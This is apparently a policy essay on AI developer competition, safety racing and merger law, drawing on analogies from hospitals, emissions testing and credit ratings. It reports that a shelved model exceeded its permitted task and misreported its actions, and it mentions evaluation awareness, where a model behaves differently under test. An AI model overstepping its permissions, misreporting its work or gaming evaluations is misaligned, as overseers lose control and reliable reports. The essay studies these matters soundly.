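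In 2006 the government tried again. Family doctors had to offer patients at least five hospitals, a website let patients compare waiting times, and hospitals received a fixed payment for each diagnosis. The American Economic Association's *When hospitals compete, do patients win?* (2016) describes a study of this reform by Martin Gaynor, Rodrigo Moreno-Serra and Carol Propper. Thirty-day survival after a heart attack was 2.3 percentage points higher at the hospitals facing the most competition than at those facing the least, with no detectable increase in spending. Propper worked on both studies, which reached opposite results despite using the same measure in the same health service.

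The second result needs some caution. Heart-attack survival is a sign of how well a hospital is run, but hospitals compete for patients who can plan ahead, and heart-attack patients go where the ambulance takes them. Moscelli, Gravelle and Siciliani (2021), in *Hospital competition and quality for non‐emergency patients in the English NHS*, looked at planned operations and found that quality fell for hip and knee replacements at public hospitals with more rivals. They think this is probably because the fixed prices meant larger losses on these operations, which left hospitals little reason to attract more patients.

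| Setting | What competitors were rewarded for | Who bore the harm | Result of more competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structures | Publishing first | Later researchers | Lower quality |
| Emissions tests | Letting cars pass | People breathing the air | More cars wrongly passed |
| Credit ratings | Generous ratings | Investors | Higher, less accurate ratings |
| English hospitals, 1990s | Low prices and short waits | Patients | More deaths after heart attacks |
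| English hospitals after 2006 | Attracting patients at a fixed price | Patients | Fewer deaths after heart attacks, but worse hip and knee replacements |

Competition improves whatever the paying customer can see and wants. In the 1990s, the people choosing hospitals wanted good care but couldn't see who provided it, so better information could help. Car owners paying for tests and bond issuers paying for ratings could already see what they were getting, but they wanted leniency because other people would bear most of the harm. Giving them more information would not have made the tests or ratings stricter.

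AI has hazards of both kinds. A company that buys a coding agent will notice if the agent deletes its files and can switch to a rival's, so competition should make that kind of failure rarer. But if a model helps a criminal break into a hospital's network, the hospital may never have been the developer's customer. Some buyers even prefer a model that refuses fewer requests. This shared hazard mostly resembles the emissions tests, so developers competing for customers could make their products more reliable and still invest too little in preventing a disaster.

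These studies don't show how large the effect would be in AI. A frontier developer has far more reputation to lose than a garage, and many more people are watching it. A pattern across thousands of garages also doesn't show what happens when the number of developers falls from five to four.

### What AI developers have written and done

Several developers' safety policies allow for pressure from rivals. Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rulebook for dangerous capabilities, has let the company lower its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protections. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

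The last condition stops OpenAI from lowering its safeguards to its rival's level, but the least careful developer still determines how far they can fall. The condition about overall risk also gets weaker as more companies use it. Suppose one unprotected model already enables 1,000 cyberattacks a year and each additional model would add 50. Each company could call its own addition small, but four companies would together add 200.

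Anthropic's policy used to contain a similar clause. In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy and dropped a promise to stop training if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that one-sided commitments made little sense while competitors raced ahead. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework listed some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would achieve little if only one company adopted them.

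A clause shows that a company expects this pressure, but not that the pressure has changed what it does. Kaplan's explanation is stronger evidence because it concerns a promise that Anthropic dropped. But companies have a motive to blame their rivals, since that sounds better than saying a promise had become expensive to keep.

Testing time is closer to actual behaviour. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days to evaluate its newest models, compared with months for earlier ones. The newspaper's sources blamed competition. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. Both explanations could be true, and we can't tell from the number of days alone. Companies also release models more often now, so each one may differ less from the last. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and two more GPT-6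 models later that month, and planned another for October, as Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. On that schedule, six months of testing would delay a model until several newer ones were ready.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has tried to measure safety practice more broadly. Its December 2025 AI Safety Index gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and every other company it graded a D or lower. The spread shows that companies in the same race can behave quite differently, so competition doesn't fully determine how careful they are. But the index can't show whether they would all do better with fewer rivals, because every developer in it has rivals. Grades also depend partly on what companies publish, so a careful but secretive developer can score badly.

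### The model OpenAI shelved

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). The model was supposed to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. But *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it did worse than GPT-6 Astra in two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within the task it had permission to do and one of whether it accurately reported what it had done.

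A company that always put speed first would have released it. OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to hurry, since Anthropic's revenue had overtaken its own that summer. The case therefore refutes the crudest version of the race argument, but it is weaker evidence against the more careful version, for two reasons.

The decision probably did OpenAI little harm, because it already had a strong new product on sale and could wait. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, and OpenAI described it as better than Anthropic's most advanced models, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026).

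Customers would also notice these faults, and nobody wants to buy an agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did. GPT-6.1 Astra therefore resembles the English hospitals after 2006, where competition encouraged quality. Its cancellation is weaker evidence of how OpenAI would treat a model that served its customers well but endangered everyone else.

OpenAI's earlier decision, in August, to pause parts of its work on GPT-6 Astra is more relevant to that question. It paused the work because of the model's hacking abilities, which mainly threaten outsiders. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this possibly the first public example of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically over cyber risk. OpenAI added safety testing and first released the model to a limited set of organizations, as Axios' *Welcome to the AGI era* (2026)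 reports. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that the model could, with the right tools, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

OpenAI accepted a delay to protect outsiders even though it was in a close race, but its motives are harder to establish. The Pentagon had banned Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model whose hacking abilities had already drawn regulators' attention, and OpenAI may have wanted to avoid the same treatment. If so, the threat of government action helped bring about a delay that market pressure alone would not have.

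Neither case shows how many models a company would have held back with fewer rivals, or how many it released despite doubts it did not announce. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company should not be the one to make it.

### What a government could track

Better evidence would require regular figures from every frontier developer. Three indicators are practical to collect, but a company could distort each of them.

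The most direct measure of the trade-off is the share of computing power a developer spends on safety. A developer could inflate this share by relabelling work. Training a model to follow instructions makes it safer but also helps it sell, so a company could count the whole cost as safety investment. It could also calculate the share from a smaller total, such as the computing power it had at an earlier date. In 2023 OpenAI promised one safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured up to that date. If a company made such a promise when it had 100,000 chips and then grew to 1.74 million, Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI at the end of 2025, the promised 20,000 chips would be about 1% of the new total. A regulator would need a common definition of safety spending, the total amount of computing power and the right to inspect how the company classified individual projects. Even an honest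 figure would not measure speed, and in Gan's model developers that had to spend more on safety also moved faster.

Counting testing days is simpler, but a company could start counting while it was still training the model, or give testers a weaker version than the one it sells. Garages do something similar, called clean scanning, when they plug the test computer into a clean car of the same make and model instead of the faulty one. Bennett and colleagues mention a case in Atlanta where garages passed 1,400 faulty cars this way in five months. The remedy in AI would be to record which version the testers had, how many hours they worked on it and what the developer changed afterwards.

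Longer testing doesn't guarantee safety either. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in every setting. One reason for caution is that a model may recognize a test and behave differently during it, which is called evaluation awareness.

Delayed releases are the most visible indicator and the easiest to fake. A company could announce an unrealistic date and then present an ordinary engineering delay as caution. Even a sincere delay is hard to interpret. In July 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed an open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can download and run, to allow more safety tests, because "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back," according to The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety*. He gave no new date, but OpenAI released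 the model less than four weeks later. Outsiders couldn't tell what the extra tests had found or whether the model would otherwise have been ready on time.

A regulator could solve part of this problem by having developers confidentially file their planned release dates and pass marks before testing begins. It would then also learn about models that failed the tests but went on sale anyway, which a count of delays leaves out.

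Officials could use these records to begin testing whether competition causes developers to shorten testing. They could compare testing time for models released within a month of a rival's launch with testing time for other models. The sample would be small, so only a large difference would stand out from chance. If testing time typically varied by 15 days and each group had 25 releases, the difference would have to be at least about eight or nine days. Rival launches also cluster when the technology advances, so officials would have to compare models of similar capability.

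Officials should also check the figures against what happens after release, as Becker and Milbourn did when they compared ratings with later defaults. If models that passed with high marks cause as many serious incidents as models that barely passed, the marks are a poor measure of safety. Surprise inspections would help too. In 2010, New York carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits of its testing stations and suspended or revoked 175 licences. A regulator should also keep some of its measures unannounced and change them from time to time, because the hospitals of the 1990s shortened their waiting lists while more of their heart-attack patients died.

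## Deciding how many developers to allow

Studies of garages, rating agencies and hospitals suggest that rivals can make a company less careful, but a government can't work out from these studies how many AI developers are too many. Most of the mathematical models support a small number. The arguments for a larger number are about power, resilience and price, which those models mostly leave out.

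### Why fewer might be safer

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses people across a wide range of mental work. Each company divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of arriving first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely but delays arrival. In the model, if more companies share the same total resources, more of the total goes into speed, so AGI comes sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

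In this model, unlike Gan's, competition reduces safety investment. By the same logic, a merger would move some chips and staff back to safety work, even if the merged company had no more of either than the two companies had together before.

The model also has a critical number of companies, below which a company expects to benefit from achieving AGI and above which companies race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Companies A and B from the earlier example show how this can happen. Suppose whoever finishes first builds the only AGI, and it carries a 30% risk of the disaster that costs each company $40 billion. If A wins, it gets its $10 billion prize but expects to lose $12 billion from the disaster, for a net expected loss of $2 billion. If B wins, A expects to lose the full $12 billion. A would prefer that nobody built AGI, but if B is going to try anyway,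 A is $10 billion better off winning. In an article by the University of Chicago's policy school, UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda similarly explains that a catastrophe also hurts companies that stay out, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result in a separate model of when to deploy. A's expected loss of $12 billion is the same whoever wins, so it cancels out when A compares winning with losing, and even a disaster ten times as costly wouldn't deter A. This holds only if AGI is equally dangerous whoever builds it. If A believed its own AGI would be much riskier than B's, A might do better by losing.

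In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving every company more resources always brings AGI forward. If there are fewer companies than the critical number, it can also make AGI safer, because each company has enough to put into safety as well as speed, but if there are more, it makes AGI more dangerous. A government that had already reduced the number of developers could therefore do harm by rationing computing power. Dziuda suggests combining limits on the number of competitors with support for those that remain.

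It's hard to tell whether the real industry has more or fewer developers than the critical number, since that number depends on the size of the prize and of the danger, and nobody has measured either. UChicago Harris points out that the model would explain why some AI executives warn of catastrophe while spending billions to build the technology. But an executive who expected to be more careful than everyone else would behave the same way.

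In Gan's model, each developer has its own chips instead of a share of a fixed total, and risk still rises with the number of developers. The table uses his formula with the baseline prize.

| Developers | Hurdle per month | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
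| Four | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Five | 12.5% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

According to the table, a merger that left two developers instead of three would cut the risk by 22 percentage points, while one that left four instead of five would make no difference. The lack of difference between four and five results from Gan's decision to fit κ, the importance of a head start, to a race between three developers. With κ set that way, developers in a race of four or five already put the maximum of 95% into going faster, since the other 5% goes to safety.

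If he had fitted κ so that five developers spent half their computing power on capability research, the same formula would give a hurdle of 8.3% for five developers, 7.0% for four and 5.4% for three. Every merger would then slow the race. Epoch AI counts five American frontier developers, so this version may be closer to the real industry. The table therefore doesn't establish that only the last few mergers matter.

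The table also assumes that, at any given speed, five developers together are no more dangerous than two. Gan also tries assuming that each developer adds the same hazard however many others there are. The hurdle is then 7.5% for two developers, 8.3% for three, 8.0% for four and 7.5% for five. Beyond three, each developer slows down a little as others join, because the same prize is a smaller part of what the industry stands to gain. Total risk still rises, because a disaster could start in more places. If speed stayed the same as in the three-developer case, total risk would be 60% with two developers and 90% with five.

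A merger between two AI developers removes one place where a disaster could start only if the merged company closes one of its two research programmes. If both teams keep training separate frontier models under one owner, the merger ends their rivalry but leaves the hazard unchanged.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises another problem with allowing many developers, the "unilateralist's curse." When any of several developers can act alone, the least cautious one decides the outcome for everyone. Suppose a model is too dangerous to release, and each developer able to build it has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one releases it is 19% with two developers and 41% with five. These figures assume that the developers judge independently. If they all relied on the same tests, they would tend to make the same mistake, and the number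 of developers would matter less.

### When competition makes companies too slow

In the models above, the only possible mistake is going too fast. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that competition can also make companies hold back too much. In their model, two companies each decide whether to release an AI now or test it first and perhaps release it later. Tests can miss a fault, but a release always reveals whether the AI is safe, and the company can then withdraw an unsafe one. If only one company releases early and its AI turns out to be safe, that company keeps more than half the market when the other follows.

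In an example with invented figures, a safe AI earns $10 billion a period from the whole market, an unsafe one costs its maker $45 billion, and each company's AI has a 20% chance of being unsafe. Suppose tests catch every fault. Releasing without testing is worth 80% of $10 billion less 20% of $45 billion, or -$1 billion, so the companies would do best together if both tested. But if both AIs are safe, the only company to skip testing will later hold 65% of the market instead of 50%, and the extra share is worth $1.5 billion.

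If the two AIs' faults are unrelated, both are safe with probability 64%. The head start is then worth $0.96 billion on average, just too little to justify skipping the tests. If the companies build their AIs in similar ways, so that the correlation between their faults is 0.5, both are safe with probability 72%. The head start is then worth $1.08 billion on average, so each company releases early. Similarity makes the race worse because a head start is valuable only when the rival's AI is also safe. If the rival's AI is unsafe, a company with a safe one gets the whole market anyway.

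Even companies with unrelated faults may rush to release. If B releases now, releasing too costs A only $0.5 billion, because the two split the market and the losses, and A avoids giving B a head start worth $0.96 billion. So if both companies are testing, or both are releasing, neither wants to switch. Choi and colleagues attribute the bad outcome in such cases to a fear of missing out.

The opposite mistake occurs when the two AIs are very similar and tests are poor. A could then learn from B's release whether its own AI is safe, without releasing it. Each company would like the other to go first, so one or both wait even though their joint profit would be higher if both released. The paper calls this insufficient entry.

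"Entry" here means an early release by one of two existing companies, so its benefit isn't an argument for licensing more developers. The benefit is what everyone learns from the release, and it depends on being able to withdraw a faulty AI and stop the harm. This is realistic for a coding agent that deletes files but not for an irreversible disaster. When the harm to society is large, the paper finds that it is usually best for neither company to release early.

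The finding about similarity is more useful for merger policy. Two developers with different methods may race less than two with the same methods, and an authority that only counts companies will overlook this difference.

A monopoly may also release at the wrong time. In the same model, its timing is right for society only if its share of the harm from a disaster equals its profits' share of the combined gains to the company and its customers. If A and B merged, the new company would bear $80 billion of a $480 billion disaster, or a sixth. It would release too early unless its customers gained at least five times as much as it earned.

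### What a small number costs

**Concentrated power.** *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) gives the most developed argument, describing how a few AI companies could come to dominate both the economy and the state. In this scenario, governments that want growth and fear falling behind other countries give AI companies looser rules. The companies use this advantage to buy up other industries, such as energy and logistics. Because AI matters for national security, the state then draws them into public-private partnerships. The resulting organizations can harm a company or an entire country by denying it access to AI. Carvalho considers this an unlikely outcome with extreme consequences (a tail risk) and sees competition policy as a critical tool for preventing it.

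Competition may only postpone concentration, however. If the first developer to automate AI research gains a permanent lead, five developers today will become one dominant developer later, and the race will have favoured whoever hurried most. Carvalho's scenario also depends on the leading companies being hard to catch, as he acknowledges. His argument is still strong against a plan for a single developer, because nobody else could offer an alternative if that developer or its government abused its position, but it is much weaker against a merger that leaves four developers.

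Choi and colleagues cite the International AI Safety Report's warning that a fault in a widely used model could disrupt banks, hospitals and government agencies at the same time. A second supplier helps only if its model doesn't share the fault. Suppose each of two models has a 10% chance of a serious flaw. The chance that both have one is 1% if the flaws are unrelated, 5.5% if their correlation is 0.5, and 10% if one model is flawed whenever the other is. Having several developers may therefore protect customers less if those developers copy one another's methods.

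Nobody knows which methods will keep very capable AI under control, and independent developers are likely to try different ones. In Gan's model, if safety research became a quarter less productive, the risk with three racing developers would rise from 75% to 89%, more than twice the reduction in risk from going from four developers to three. A merger would at least let former rivals share what they know, and a single company could fund several competing safety teams. But those teams would have the same boss, who could close down an approach that later proved to be right.

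Allowing several developers lets outsiders compare them. The Future of Life Institute's safety grades are informative partly because the companies it grades face similar problems and handle them differently. If the only developer told a regulator that a precaution was impossible, the regulator couldn't point to a rival that already took it. Inspectors with full access to the developer's models and records would partly make up for this, but they would still have to decide what counts as a good developer without another one for comparison.

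Vipra and Korinek expect a dominant developer to restrict supply and charge more, and possibly to extend its power into the markets that depend on its models. They propose regulating such companies like public utilities, with reasonable prices and equal access for customers. Whether higher prices are reason enough to block a merger depends on how dangerous AI is. Suppose a merger between A and B cost customers $15 billion. Since a disaster would cost $480 billion, the merger would have to lower the risk by just over three percentage points to be worthwhile. The two companies' untested releases together carried a risk of about 4%, so the merger would have to remove most of that risk. Gan considers risks so large that higher prices would hardly matter.

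Vipra and Korinek also want the market to stay contestable, meaning that new companies can challenge the leader. This conflicts with the safety argument for concentration, because a monopolist that might lose its position to a newcomer still has a reason to hurry. A government that permitted a monopoly for safety would therefore also have to protect it from challengers.

### Ways to have fewer racers

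#### Mergers

A merger is the easiest route to arrange, because the companies mostly handle it themselves and the authorities only have to allow it, but its effect is harder to control. Two followers that combine may catch up with a careful leader and force it to take more risks, as in the earlier example with three developers. Staff who dislike the new owner can also leave and found another developer, just as former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. Without a limit on new frontier developers, a merger may reduce their number only temporarily.

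#### One project

A government could instead combine its developers into one national project, or several allies could run a single Western project. Supporters hope this would end the competition between domestic companies, pool the companies' chips to extend the lead over China, and leave one set of secrets to guard instead of five. In Gan's formula, a developer with no rivals has a hurdle equal to the discount rate, as it would under a common rule. This would lower the risk to 6%.

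But that figure assumes no foreign competitor. If China had an equally advanced project, a Western project would be in a two-developer race, and the risk in the same model would be 53%. States may also care more about winning than companies do. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that officials could accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind, and that a race between the United States and China would make it much harder for the two countries to cooperate on safety research.

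A single Western project is therefore most attractive when its lead is long and its leaders are willing to use that lead to improve safety. If the lead is short, the project may replace a race among five companies seeking profit with a race between two governments that fear defeat. It would also fuse AI companies with the security state, which is the outcome Carvalho fears. Undoing this later would mean persuading a government to give up control of the technology.

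An international project could remove the foreign rival too, but only if every country capable of building frontier AI joined and stayed. A country that left would take its knowledge with it.

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom 2025) proposes an arrangement between a state project and an ordinary market. One or more companies would develop AGI within a framework set by government, with stronger corporate governance and protection against expropriation. Investors worldwide would be encouraged to buy shares. A country whose citizens and pension funds owned part of the leading company would lose less if that company won, so the proposal would reduce what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity.

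However, shares in the profits don't necessarily bring any influence over safety, as Amazon's and Google's largely non-voting stakes in Anthropic show. Foreign investors would also need to believe that the host government wouldn't seize the company when it became most valuable and the temptation was greatest.

#### A promise to step aside

A developer can also promise to leave the race. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI wrote that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, "we commit to stop competing with and start assisting this project." OpenAI said it would work out the details case by case, but that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

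If OpenAI honoured this promise, it would stop competing with the leader and add its own resources to the leader's, lengthening the lead without a change of ownership. But OpenAI decides whether the conditions are met. A company that thinks it is the most careful will seldom judge that a rival deserves its help, and developers rarely agree about how close AGI is.

The clause still has some formal standing, but OpenAI appears to have moved away from it. The *November update* from Not For Private Gain, a group that campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring into a more conventional company, lists the commitment and the rest of the charter as surviving the change. The charter was still on OpenAI's website in August 2026. But the new principles OpenAI published in April 2026 don't mention stepping aside for a rival, according to Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes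 since the 2018 version*. In *Our principles*, OpenAI promises to be "transparent about when, how, and why our operating principles change." Stating explicitly whether the clause is still in force would be a good way to keep that promise.

However, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman argue that commercial competition "drives progress, gives people choice, and helps prevent a concentration of power." They also propose shared safety standards.

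Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes Altman saying AGI will probably arrive during the current presidential term, which ends in January 2029. If he is right, and a careful rival is at least as likely as OpenAI to get there first, something close to the typical trigger in OpenAI's 2018 charter could already apply. A government shouldn't base its merger policy on the hope that OpenAI will agree that it does.

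A promise only to slow down achieves less. In Gan's model of three developers, when one cuts capability research almost to nothing, the other two reduce theirs only from 50% to 35% of their computing power. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, which is about 27% of the improvement from binding all three.

Rivals may even speed up in response to a small act of restraint. With N developers, they slow down only if the prize is more than N(N - 2) times the value of a developer's ordinary business. With two developers, this condition always holds. With three, the prize has to be more than three times that value, and with five, more than 15 times. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, however, expect rivals to slow down if a company can make its commitment to restraint credible. In each model, restraint is more likely to spread when there are few developers and the prize is large.

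### Adding a cautious public developer

Some governments might prefer to add a developer of their own instead. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public entrant can improve welfare in some circumstances. According to UChicago Harris, such an entrant could offer a safer path to AGI and encourage private companies to be more careful, and Switzerland is advancing a similar model.

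The example with a 30% risk of disaster shows one way this could work. A raced because it expected to lose $2 billion if it won and $12 billion if B won. If A's only rival were a public project with a 4% risk, A would expect to lose $1.6 billion if the project won, so it would rather let the project win. This requires A to believe that the project is safer and capable of winning. A public developer years behind the frontier wouldn't change A's decision, because A wouldn't expect to lose to it.

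Staying near the frontier takes speed and enormous resources, and the pressure to keep up can change an organization. OpenAI, now one of the leaders of the race, began as an attempt to create a better-motivated competitor. In an email before its founding, quoted in Not For Private Gain, Altman suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" and a structure in which the technology would belong to the world through some kind of nonprofit. He reasoned that if AI was coming anyway, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first."

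A public body would be one more place where a disaster could start. It would have no investors to satisfy, but ministers might still want it to win the race. To keep that pressure from speeding up the project, a government would need to write limits on its speed into law before the project became important, and give someone outside it the power to enforce them.

### A rule for permitting or restricting consolidation

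The case for fewer developers rests mainly on models whose results change with their assumptions, and mergers are hard to reverse. Competition authorities should therefore oppose consolidation among frontier developers by default and make exceptions when the facts of a deal are strong enough.

| Fact to establish | Favours permitting | Favours restricting |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the merging developers | The leader joins its closest rival and gains a longer lead | Two followers combine and catch up with a careful leader |
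| Research programmes after the deal | One closes | Both continue |
| Possible replacements | No other developer, at home or abroad, could soon take the vacant place | A newcomer or a foreign developer could |
| Main danger | An irreversible disaster that would mostly hurt outsiders | Faults that customers notice and punish |
| Methods | The two developers work in much the same way | They have different approaches, especially to safety |
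| Control of the merged developer | Someone independent can limit its speed and protect customers' access | It answers only to its owners or to the government of the day |
| Alternatives | Separate developers can't make or keep a safety agreement | A common rule could slow them all down without a merger |

Three of these facts should be conditions for approval on safety grounds: one research programme closes, no replacement is ready, and someone independent can limit the merged developer's speed. If any of them is missing, the deal could concentrate power while leaving the race about as dangerous as before. The other facts are matters of degree. A deal that would leave one developer needs much stronger evidence than one that would leave four, because customers and governments would have no other developer to turn to if the deal turned out badly.

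A merger among the five American developers would be hard to justify under this rule in December 2026, because Chinese developers would still be in the race. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that leading AI companies signed in September, requires safety controls and audits but, as Gan points out, doesn't limit how fast they may develop AI.

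## Applying merger law to AI developers

An authority would have to apply this rule through merger law, which addresses harm to competition, not racing. Suppose five frontier developers, A to E, sell 30%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 10% of all frontier AI services, and the two smallest, D and E, agree to merge. Three authorities would probably want to review the deal, and their legal tests are similar.

| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
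|---|---|---|---|
| Test | May the deal substantially lessen competition? | Would it significantly impede effective competition? | Can officials expect it to substantially lessen competition? |
| Deals covered | Purchases of shares or assets, however small | Lasting changes of control | Deals that give one company at least "material influence" over another |
| Duty to notify | Yes, above certain values | Yes, above certain revenues | No, but officials can call a deal in |
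| Who can stop it | A court, at the agencies' request | The European Commission | The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) |

### Notifying the deal

The American test comes from section 7 of the Clayton Act, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department enforce. According to Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, companies generally have to notify both agencies of any deal worth more than $535.5 million, and of deals above $133.9 million if the companies are large enough. The companies then have to wait 30 days, and can close the deal if the agencies do nothing in that time.

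If the agencies are worried about a merger, they issue a "second request" for documents, which extends the waiting period. The Justice Department introduced a narrower version of this request in 2026, and Law360's *Assessing DOJ Antitrust's New, Faster Merger Review Option* describes it as a sign of a friendlier attitude to business. The agencies also get less information at the start than they did a year ago, because a Texas court struck down a more demanding notification form in February 2026 and the old one returned in March.

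To stop the merger, the agencies have to persuade a judge. The FTC also has an in-house court, but it now challenges mergers only in federal court, according to Law360's *FTC's Ferguson*.

Merger law covers more deals than companies must notify to the agencies. The duty to notify applies to acquisitions of voting shares, assets and control of unincorporated businesses, so an investor can usually buy non-voting shares, such as those Amazon and Google hold in Anthropic, without filing. The agencies can still challenge such a purchase at any time, but they have to find out about it some other way.

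SpaceX's merger with xAI in February 2026, a share exchange that valued xAI at $250 billion, illustrates another gap. Chambers explains that companies need to notify regulators of a merger only if ownership passes from one ultimate parent to another, and that a parent is someone with at least half the votes or the power to appoint half the directors. If Elon Musk already controlled both companies in this sense, one of the year's largest AI deals counted legally as an internal reorganization. The deal gave xAI a much richer parent but didn't reduce the number of frontier developers, since SpaceX wasn't one.

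### Defining the market and calculating the index

Officials next decide which products compete with D's and E's. They usually imagine a single company that controls every product in a proposed market, and ask whether it could profitably raise prices by about 5% or make its terms worse. If too many customers would switch to other products, the proposed market is too narrow, and officials add those products to it.

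Once they have defined the market, they can measure its concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares. For the five developers, the index is 900 + 625 + 400 + 225 + 100, or 2,250. A merger raises the index by twice the product of the two firms' shares, so a merger of D and E would add 2 × 15 × 10, or 300, and bring it to 2,550.

The American agencies compare these figures with their merger guidelines of December 2023. The Trump administration kept them, and the FTC announced in February 2025 that they were in effect, because rewriting guidelines is expensive and constant changes damage the agencies' credibility. Chambers described both agencies as still using them in July 2026, and no replacement appears to have followed by December. *US FTC leaning on merger guidelines to assess AI deals* (Brown, 2026) reports that Michael Franchak, an FTC lawyer,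 said in January 2026 that the guidelines help the agency with AI mergers because the field is so volatile.

The Congressional Research Service (2024) compares the 2023 thresholds with those from 2010. Crowell & Moring's *A New Playbook For M&A In The EU* (2026) gives the European equivalents, taken from a draft published in April.

| Guidelines | Threshold | Result for D and E |
|---|---|---|
| US, 2010 | Index above 2,500 and a rise of more than 200 | Presumed harmful, just |
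| US, 2023 (in force) | Index above 1,800 and a rise of more than 100 | Presumed illegal |
| US, 2023, additional test | Combined share above 30% and a rise of more than 100 | Not met, since the combined share is 25% |
| EU, April 2026 draft | Harm unlikely if the combined share is below 25%; or below 50% with a rise below 150; or the index is below 1,000; or between 1,000 and 2,000 with a rise below 250 | Outside all four safe harbours |

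D and E can try to rebut the American presumption, and falling outside the European safe harbours only means the Commission will look more closely. Still, the two systems can lead to opposite initial conclusions about the same merger. If E had 9% of the market and the third developer 21%, the merged company would have 24%. Under the European draft, harm would be considered unlikely. The American index would rise by 270 to 2,542, so the agencies would still presume the deal was illegal.

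The choice of market matters even more. Suppose officials decide that Chinese models compete with American ones, and that four Chinese developers each have 5% of the wider market. The American shares shrink to 24%, 20%, 16%, 12% and 8%, and the index starts at 1,540. The same merger now adds 192, bringing the index to 1,732, which is below the American threshold. A lawyer for D and E would therefore try to show that Chinese models are good enough to compete with American ones.

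### What market shares leave out

Sales are a poor guide to who can build the next frontier model. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue during 2026, although it had about a third less computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. A laboratory that employs fifty outstanding researchers but sells nothing has a market share of zero, so buying it does not raise the index of market concentration.

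Officials could calculate the index from computing power instead. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI has 28% of the five American developers' total, Google DeepMind 26%, Anthropic 19%, Meta 16% and SpaceXAI 10%. The index is about 2,215, close to the invented example, and a merger of Meta and SpaceXAI would add about 330. The merged developer would have the equivalent of 1.62 million H100 chips, slightly more than Google DeepMind and not far behind OpenAI. Such a merger could take away a careful leader's lead and push it to cut back on safety.

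A merger of OpenAI and Google DeepMind would add about 1,460 points, more than four times as many. It would also lengthen the lead over everyone else, which in the Armstrong model lets the leader be more careful. So an authority that relied on the index would be tougher on the deal with the better safety argument. There are good reasons to fear a merger of the top two, but they concern power and prices.

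European officials have begun to look beyond market shares. The European Commission (2026) describes a new section in its draft merger guidelines on "dynamic competitive potential," for markets where shares are missing or misleading because innovations haven't gone on sale. The Commission adopted the final guidelines on 7 December 2026, and they apply to deals notified after 1 January 2027, according to EUbusiness' *EU revises merger guidelines to reflect changing global realities* (2026). The guidelines cover "killer acquisitions," in which a company buys a potential rival to close down its work, for the first time.

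The guidelines also contain an "Innovation Shield" for purchases of start-ups and research projects that officials consider unproblematic. For overlapping projects, the April draft required, among other conditions, that at least three comparable independent projects remain. Counting projects this way is sensible for medicines in development, but in AI the three remaining projects could all rely on the same safety method. The shield might then cover the purchase of the only laboratory trying a different one.

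### Consolidating without a merger

D and E could also join forces without merging in the ordinary sense.

#### Partnerships and stakes

In a typical cloud partnership, a technology company invests in an AI developer, and the developer spends much of the money on the investor's computing power. The FTC studied the partnerships of Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon and Microsoft with Anthropic and OpenAI, and published a staff report in January 2025, which White & Case's *Eyes on AI* summarizes. The investors had significant rights to a share of revenue, some exclusive rights, and access to the developers' staff and intellectual property. FTC staff thought these deals could make it harder for other developers to get computing power and engineers, and costlier for a developer to switch cloud companies.

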